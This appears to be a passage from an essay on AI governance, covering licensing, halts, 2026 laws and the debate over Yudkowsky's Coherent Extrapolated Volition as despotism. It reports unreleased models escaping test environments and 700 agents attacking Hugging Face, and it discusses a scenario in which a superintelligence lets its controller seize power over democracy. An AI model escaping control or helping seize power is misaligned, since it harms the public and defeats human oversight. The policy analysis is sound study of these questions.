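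If a company's AI reaches the level and becomes vastly superhuman six weeks later, the inspectors' report will still be about seven weeks away. If the machine has bad goals, the report will come too late for anyone to act on it. If the same rise takes ten years, the inspectors have time for about forty such tests and can withdraw the licence after any of them. They can also learn from accidents while the machines are still weak enough for people to survive such accidents.

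Hughes could improve the rule by requiring the licence before anyone builds the system. The six weeks would then matter much less, since officials would decide before the system existed. But inspectors would have to judge a machine that nobody has run, and they would have to find every unlicensed project, because one is enough to kill everybody. Hibbard thought outlaws would be slow, since they would have to hide their computers and their experts. Yudkowsky did not think officials could judge even the designs of companies that cooperated.

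In the ten-year case, Yudkowsky can no longer use his best argument, that the first machine decides everything. His remaining argument is his low opinion of committees, which supports writing better rules as much as having none. For Hughes's proposal to work, other countries must still adopt the rule, and the licensed systems must be able to contain an unlicensed one. Ten years also gives more groups time to catch up.

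People also partly control the speed of a takeoff, because they decide how much computing power to give a system and when to start. *First look* (Axios, 2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. The group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence forever, but it thinks they can delay it long enough to prepare. Hughes had wanted policies to slow a takeoff since 2006. If such policies work, licensing might do some good where it would otherwise be nearly useless.

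### Yudkowsky's call for a halt

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that halting a technology "tends to require an impossible unanimous strategy", but he now wants governments to impose such a halt on AI. In an essay for Time in March 2023 he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, with no exception for militaries and with governments tracking every advanced graphics chip sold. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued for an international halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty that would cap the computing power used to train AI and require monitoring of large collections of chips.

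MIRI once expected nothing workable from Congress, but it now hopes that a federal law will help bring about a treaty. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* discusses a bill that could lead to recommendations for licensing, monitoring or a new agency. MIRI's staff wrote that passing the bill could lay the foundation for international coordination, which they think is needed because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

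Hardware may be part of the explanation. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that controlling AI was nothing like controlling uranium, because the raw materials for AI were already in everyone's phone and dishwasher. But the leading AI systems of the 2020s were built using huge data centres full of specialised chips, which very few factories can make. Hibbard had predicted the expensive computers in 2003 and had suggested applying controls at the chip factories. Inspectors can look for this hardware, at least until cheaper methods let small groups build equally capable systems.

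Yudkowsky has therefore conceded part of Hughes's case. He accepts that governments have to act and that it can be right to delay the Singularity, an idea Hughes had to raise cautiously with the Institute's audience. But a halt does not require democratic control over how AI is built. Officials can enforce one by finding data centres and counting chips, without knowing how to make an AI friendly or asking voters what goals it should have. So Yudkowsky can support a halt and still believe everything he wrote about Congress in 2003.

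Hughes wanted elected governments to decide who may build and own powerful AI, and how to share what it produces. A halt would postpone those decisions, and it could be undemocratic if a few powerful states imposed it on the rest. But it would at least give voters time to take part before a company decides for them.

### Rules and proposals in 2026

Hughes's worry about software loose on the world's networks looks much less eccentric than it did in 2007. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes how unreleased models escaped from their test environments and attacked outside systems. In one case, 700 OpenAI agents together broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Hughes had feared programs that evolved on their own or were released by accident or malice, but these models came from a leading laboratory. MPR News reported in *St. Thomas AI ethics expert* (2026) that in September the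 heads of the top American AI companies called for a global slowdown.

MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, concluded that rules about releasing a model come too late, because these attacks happened during research and testing. They want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI experiments. Hughes's licence would need the same correction, because a rule that applies only when somebody wants to use a finished machine does nothing about one that escapes during testing.

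The laws now in force or about to take effect are milder than a licence. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53 makes large AI developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. These resemble the laws that Yudkowsky imagined in 2008 for a world in which no single AI could cause a catastrophe. They are useful if we live in that world, but a report filed three days after a hard takeoff would come too late.

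The federal government has come closer to licensing AI without passing a law. A June 2026 executive order asked companies to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. This was supposed to be voluntary, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice. Hughes had pointed to export controls as a model, and he was right that states could use them on AI. But he wanted accountable government, and the public has little control over a licence that officials grant at their discretion under rules no legislature has debated.

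Hughes's suggestion of a ban has also reached Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), published by Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain traits that might lead to it. It has not become law. Hughes had also suggested reserving the most powerful AI for the state, which none of these measures would do.

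Yudkowsky's demand for an enforceable rule is still hard to meet. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), criticised a proposed framework that attaches testing, whistleblower and liability provisions to "severe risk" without defining the term. No agreed tests exist for loss of control or for an AI's ability to improve itself, and the framework would have a government body develop them later with the companies that body is supposed to measure. A licensing office would have the same trouble deciding whom to refuse a licence.

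Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, would license engineers instead of machines. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products and, like doctors, would set and enforce their own professional standards. Sharma, like Yudkowsky, doubts that government has the expertise to solve the problem alone. The plan would give engineers some independence from their employers, which might have pleased Hibbard, but it would leave much of the power with unelected experts.

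Hughes's recent work focuses more on the social wage than on licences. In the IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, he names AI as the main source of accelerating technological change and describes drafting a new policy programme with the political consultant Eli Zupnick. An IEET newsletter (2026) mentions discussions of basic income, progressive taxes, sovereign wealth funds and the democratisation of AI. It adds that OpenAI now favours a basic income too, though a company can support that without letting the public decide what it may build.

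## The 2010 charge that Coherent Extrapolated Volition is despotism

Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) is a plan for what a superintelligence should do once somebody has built it and knows how to set its goals, whereas licences and treaties limit who may build one. In January 2010 Hughes described CEV as enlightened despotism, the rule of someone who claims to know people's interests better than they do.

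### How CEV works

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) explained the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky said that Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

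CEV extends this to everyone alive. The AI would model people's minds and work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up farther together. The wish to be a better person matters because people disown some of their desires. If Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred, the AI would not count the murder as something Fred wants. Growing up together matters because people form many of their values through living with other people.

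Some of these predictions would be less certain than others. Yudkowsky used "spread" for how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is, "muddle" for how far it contradicts itself, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain to the person as he is now. Fred would accept box B at once, so the distance is short. If the distance were long, he would not understand his own extrapolated wish.

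The AI would then look for coherence, which means strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes without strong disagreement from others. Strength and clarity would count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one shared by 60%. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. Where wishes diverge, the AI should leave the options open and wait for people to decide. If the predictions become too chaotic, it should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

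Yudkowsky intended CEV as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for working out what humanity would want in its place, rather than a permanent government. The answer might be a constitution, a legislature, another kind of AI or no AI at all. The rules about how much agreement the AI needs are a weak safeguard, because two days after writing them he decided that they might make the starting design too hard to replace, and he no longer promised to include them.

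### Yudkowsky's motives and the human checks

Several of Yudkowsky's reasons for the design concern legitimacy. He wanted to avoid hijacking humanity's destiny, and he thought the programmers were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. He also wanted to keep humanity in charge. As people grew wiser, their decisions would come to match their volitions, and direct voting would gradually take over.

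He also hoped to give people no reason to fight over the starting design. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers skilled enough to build a Friendly AI and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. Neither side would want the other to write its beliefs into the AI, whether their religion or his atheism. He thought the best advice either side could give the other was to extrapolate everybody's volition, so he followed it himself. He admitted that he didn't know whether two real projects of this kind would agree.

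The paper also describes a possible human check, the "Last Judge", a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky was not sure that the finished theory would require one. The programmers could also stop the AI until the launch, but they could not adjust its conclusions to suit themselves. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he wrote. After the launch, the AI would run without the programmers.

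These checks might prevent a disaster, but the programmers or someone they appoint would control them. The only pre-launch vote by living people that Yudkowsky mentioned was a vote by the programming team on whether to get rid of the AI.

### Hughes's argument

Hughes (2010), in *Problems of Transhumanism*, began with a disagreement among Enlightenment thinkers. Some trusted free people to find out what was good for them, while others hoped that an enlightened monarch would impose reason from above. Voltaire said he would rather obey one lion than 200 rats. Some monarchs did bring in reforms, including Joseph II of Austria, who abolished serfdom and restricted the power of the Catholic Church. Hughes found the same thinking in Napoleon, in defences of colonialism, and in H. G. Wells's *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933), in which a "Dictatorship of the Air" rules benevolently for a hundred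 years after a world war.

He thought transhumanists had inherited this disagreement. In the WTA's 2005 and 2007 surveys of its members, a third of respondents would not say that multi-party democracies with civil liberties were the best of the existing political systems. This shows a lack of enthusiasm for democracy, but not a wish for a despot. Hughes himself noted that libertarians such as Max More and Peter Thiel criticised every form of government and had never advocated enlightened despotism.

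Hughes turned next to Nick Bostrom's "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control matters such as taxation and the division of territory. Bostrom thought a singleton might be needed to prevent nuclear war, bioterrorism and competition that pushed human evolution in a direction people would regret. It could be a dictatorship, a superintelligence or a democratic world republic. Hughes had wanted a United Nations with an army and the power to tax, which is close to the democratic version. He therefore objected to a supreme power that does not answer to the people under it.

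Hughes accused Yudkowsky of unconsciously repeating the Marxist-Leninist idea of a party that perfectly reflects the general will. Such a party says that the masses suffer from "false consciousness" and can learn their true interests only under its guidance. It treats any objection from them as proof of how much guidance they need.

Yudkowsky agreed with much of this about human rulers. He wrote that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition over Fred's protests, because humans are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives. But he thought different precautions applied to an AI. The comparison with Leninism therefore depends on whether an AI should be treated differently from a human ruler.

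### Hughes's quotations

Hughes's best evidence was Yudkowsky's answer to the question of what happens if someone disagrees with the CEV. In the passage Hughes quoted, Yudkowsky said that arguing with your own extrapolated volition is silly, dangerous and harmful. Hughes left out the next paragraph, where Yudkowsky responded to dissent in a way a Leninist party would not. He wrote that the extrapolation might be wrong and that a CEV "has no moral authority". He said he was "not under the slightest obligation" to change his opinions to match it, and that he needed to make his own decisions so that he could someday grow up and vote.

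The end of the same answer supports Hughes's objection better than the part he quoted. Yudkowsky guessed that it would hurt people if a CEV argued with them or even displayed its reasoning, and he wanted one that would "shut up and help". People would be free to disagree with such a machine, but they could not examine its reasons or petition anyone.

Hughes also exaggerated in his paraphrases. He wrote that Yudkowsky wanted humanity to give up governing itself and expected the first superintelligence to be the last government humans would ever know. Yudkowsky had described CEV as a breathing space in which humanity could grow up, and guessed that people would want it to give emergency first aid rather than decide their futures. But Yudkowsky did distrust voters. He called direct voting a bad idea for the present because people's decisions don't match their volitions.

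Hughes soon faced a similar charge himself. He had ended his essay by saying that he too would be tempted by an enlightened despot if he could convince himself there was no other way forward. Charles Rubin, writing for the conservative journal *The New Atlantis*, took this as a sign that transhumanists would really like one. In *New Atlantis' Response to Hughes' Problems of Transhumanism*, Munkittrick (2010) replied that Hughes had rejected despotism and was only admitting its appeal. A supporter of the Singularity Institute commented that Hughes's side treated the Institute much as Rubin had treated Hughes. In *James Hughes* (2011), the philosopher Russell Blackford called Hughes's essay important but "a bit inconclusive".

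### Corruption and error

Hughes also quoted a 2007 defence of CEV by Michael Anissimov, which the Institute had published. Anissimov argued, as Yudkowsky had in 2001, that power corrupts humans because of how they evolved and that an AI built without selfish motives could be immune. Hughes presented this as a claim that AI despotism would be "completely trustworthy", which is stronger than anything in the passage he quoted.

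Anissimov's argument shows that the record of human despots is a poor guide to machines. But power can go wrong without corruption, as with the paperclip-making AI, which kills everyone because its makers gave it the wrong goal. The leading AI systems of the 2020s also learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so they were not free of human influence. Anissimov later wrote *A Critique of Democracy* (2015), a guide for "neoreactionaries", which makes Hughes's suspicion of him look shrewd but doesn't affect the evolutionary argument.

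A better reply to the charge of Leninism is that CEV includes everyone. A revolutionary party has class enemies, whereas Yudkowsky would extrapolate the wishes even of people who hated him, and would not let the programmers choose the result. But being included doesn't give people power, just as being counted equally in a census gives them no control over the government.

The Institute had also thought about its programmers' mistakes for years. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had analysed how an AI's psychology was likely to differ from a human's. He wrote in 2004 that as soon as he accepted that choosing an AI's morality was a problem, he asked what would happen if the programmers didn't get it right on the first try. His answer was CEV, because people's extrapolated wishes could correct a moral error that the programmers shared. CEV helps less if the programmers wrongly define what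 it means to know more or to be a better person, because the AI would use that definition to look for the mistake. Yudkowsky hoped that the AI could use a roughly adequate definition to find a better one.

### A vote compared with CEV

Suppose that 100 people live in a town and 60 of them vote to drain a marsh, but 90 would reject the plan on reflection. Under majority rule, the town drains the marsh. CEV would probably prevent it, provided that the 90 would be clear and firm in rejecting it. At least 50 of the 60 supporters would have changed their minds, so the AI would be overruling their actual votes because of what they would think on reflection.

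If the voters would change their minds on learning that the marsh protects the town from floods, they are like Fred with his boxes and would probably thank the AI. If they would change their minds only after decades of moral growth, they would feel that the AI was imposing a stranger's values on them. An elected council could tell them about the floods and hold a second vote. If the AI's prediction were right, the plan would lose by 90 to 10 and the voters would know why. CEV would get the same result faster, but if the prediction were wrong, nobody would find out.

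Suppose that reflection would leave the town split 55 to 45 in favour of draining the marsh, with equally strong feelings on both sides. A vote on those opinions would pass the plan by ten votes. Under CEV, the AI would find no coherence and leave the decision to the town, which would still need a council or a ballot to make it. But if the 55 hardly cared and the 45 cared a great deal, the AI might block the plan. The result would then depend on the AI's measurement of how strongly people feel, which the townspeople could not check.

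### Minority rights

Neither a vote nor CEV guarantees the rights of the people who lose. Yudkowsky called it "a real possibility" that 80% of extrapolated humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He still refused to write a bill of rights into the starting design. He said that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and that imposing his own list would amount to taking over the world. The most he could offer as a safeguard was the Last Judge.

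Ronald Bailey, a libertarian science writer, had complained in Reason's *Transhumanism and the Limits of Democracy* (2009) that Hughes put majority decisions above minority rights. Bailey was writing about biotechnology, and thought voters should not decide matters such as whether parents may select an embryo. In 2002 British regulators had refused to let Michelle and Jayson Whitaker select one whose tissue would match their sick son's. The Whitakers went to the United States for the procedure, and Michelle gave birth to a matching brother in 2003. Six years later both boys were reportedly healthy.

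Bailey was right about the Whitakers, whose choice harmed nobody. But a superintelligence would affect everyone, so its builders cannot defend it as a private choice. He was also a little unfair to Hughes, who in 2010 named bodily autonomy and reproductive freedom among the values that neither companies nor states should lightly override.

### Building, designing and overruling the AI

CEV cannot settle whether to build a superintelligence, because nobody can consult humanity's extrapolated volition until a machine can work it out. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, objected that the plan neglected politics before the Singularity. He inferred that it depended on the Institute finishing before Google, Microsoft and the American military. Even if the Institute was ahead, he expected the government to take over the project, as it had tried to suppress a Wisconsin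 professor's encryption device in the late 1970s. He also asked what would stop somebody else from building a different AI if the Institute's found no coherent volition and shut itself down.

Hibbard also doubted that predictions of humanity's wishes would ever converge. This is a weaker objection, because CEV needs agreement on only a few important matters. His question about rivals is harder to answer, because a safe shutdown protects people from the Institute's machine but not from one built by a rival.

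CEV does propose a starting design for the AI, and it is fairer than writing in the programmers' own morality, but the programmers would have chosen it, not the public. Yudkowsky conceded this when he wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

It is less clear whether people could overrule the AI later. Their extrapolated volition could rewrite it or switch it off, and their actual protests would carry some weight, but the AI would decide how much, at least until direct voting took over. By contrast, voters can remove a government without its agreement that they would still want to if they were wiser.

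Yudkowsky later became more cautious. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he recommends CEV only for a project that is extremely confident it can give an AI complicated goals, and probably for its second AI. The first should carry out a limited task that removes the immediate danger. This is sensible engineering, but it means a small group would take the decisive step before any AI had been used to work out humanity's wishes.

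The later account still includes everyone alive, partly because people who disagree about everything else might accept that rule in advance. One commenter replied that the rich could equally demand that people be weighted by their present influence, and that equal shares would take influence away from researchers, investors and regulators, whose cooperation the project needs. Yudkowsky still wanted minorities with strong preferences to be able to block things, so that a few people who cared intensely about animals could protect them from a mostly indifferent majority. In 2023 he accepted Thomas Cederborg's warning about one way of doing this, in which bargaining starts from a lottery that could make anyone dictator. The 1% who would truly like to create a hell for everyone else could then demand the whole future in return for not doing so.

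He also suggested a check in case most people turned out to be selfish. The AI would extrapolate the wishes of those who had contributed to the project, weighted by contribution, and let them accept or reject the result for humanity as a whole. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without the parts of people's wishes that would ignore others if given unchecked power. If the contributors rejected that version too, the attempt would end. They could not write the result, but only they could veto it. In 2004 Yudkowsky had said that programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else, so Hughes's charge fits this version better than the one he attacked.

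### Democracy after superintelligence

Two works from 2026 disagree about whether democracy could survive superintelligence. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib argue that markets and democratic government are the best institutions even for a future full of advanced AI. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge, even if they don't know the best policy in advance. This ability becomes more valuable as the future becomes harder to predict and bad policies become easier to make permanent. Goldstein and Salib admit that democracy would need new rules, since anyone who could copy AI voters cheaply could buy an election.

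The essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* reaches the opposite conclusion, even for a superintelligence that does what its makers intend. In its scenario, the head of an American military research project builds one and decides to seize power. The president could send the army, but the AI could defeat it, and Congress could do even less. Democracy would then last only as long as whoever controlled the AI allowed.

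Much of this disagreement is about how concentrated power will be. Goldstein and Salib point out that no institution has ever had the uncontested dominance that would let it fix a society's values permanently, and they see no obvious path to one from a liberal democracy. The essay expects a superintelligence to provide that dominance, unless progress is slow, many people control AI, and no new system can overpower all the copies of the previous one. The speed of progress also divided Hughes and Yudkowsky over licensing.

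The essay's other exception is a superintelligence that protects democracy. Such a machine would have to refuse orders to abolish democracy, so nobody could correct the machine if its makers had defined democracy badly. CEV avoids part of this problem because people's extrapolated wishes could replace the original design, but it has to get those wishes right.

Goldstein and Salib prefer an AI that thinks about what is good and then has to argue for its conclusions in public, with no special power to carry them out. In the town with the marsh, it would explain the danger of floods and let people vote again. They suspect it might fail to persuade anyone of an unfamiliar idea. A commenter on the other essay feared instead that a superintelligence could manipulate public opinion to get any result it liked. The second vote would then be no better evidence of what the town wanted than the first.
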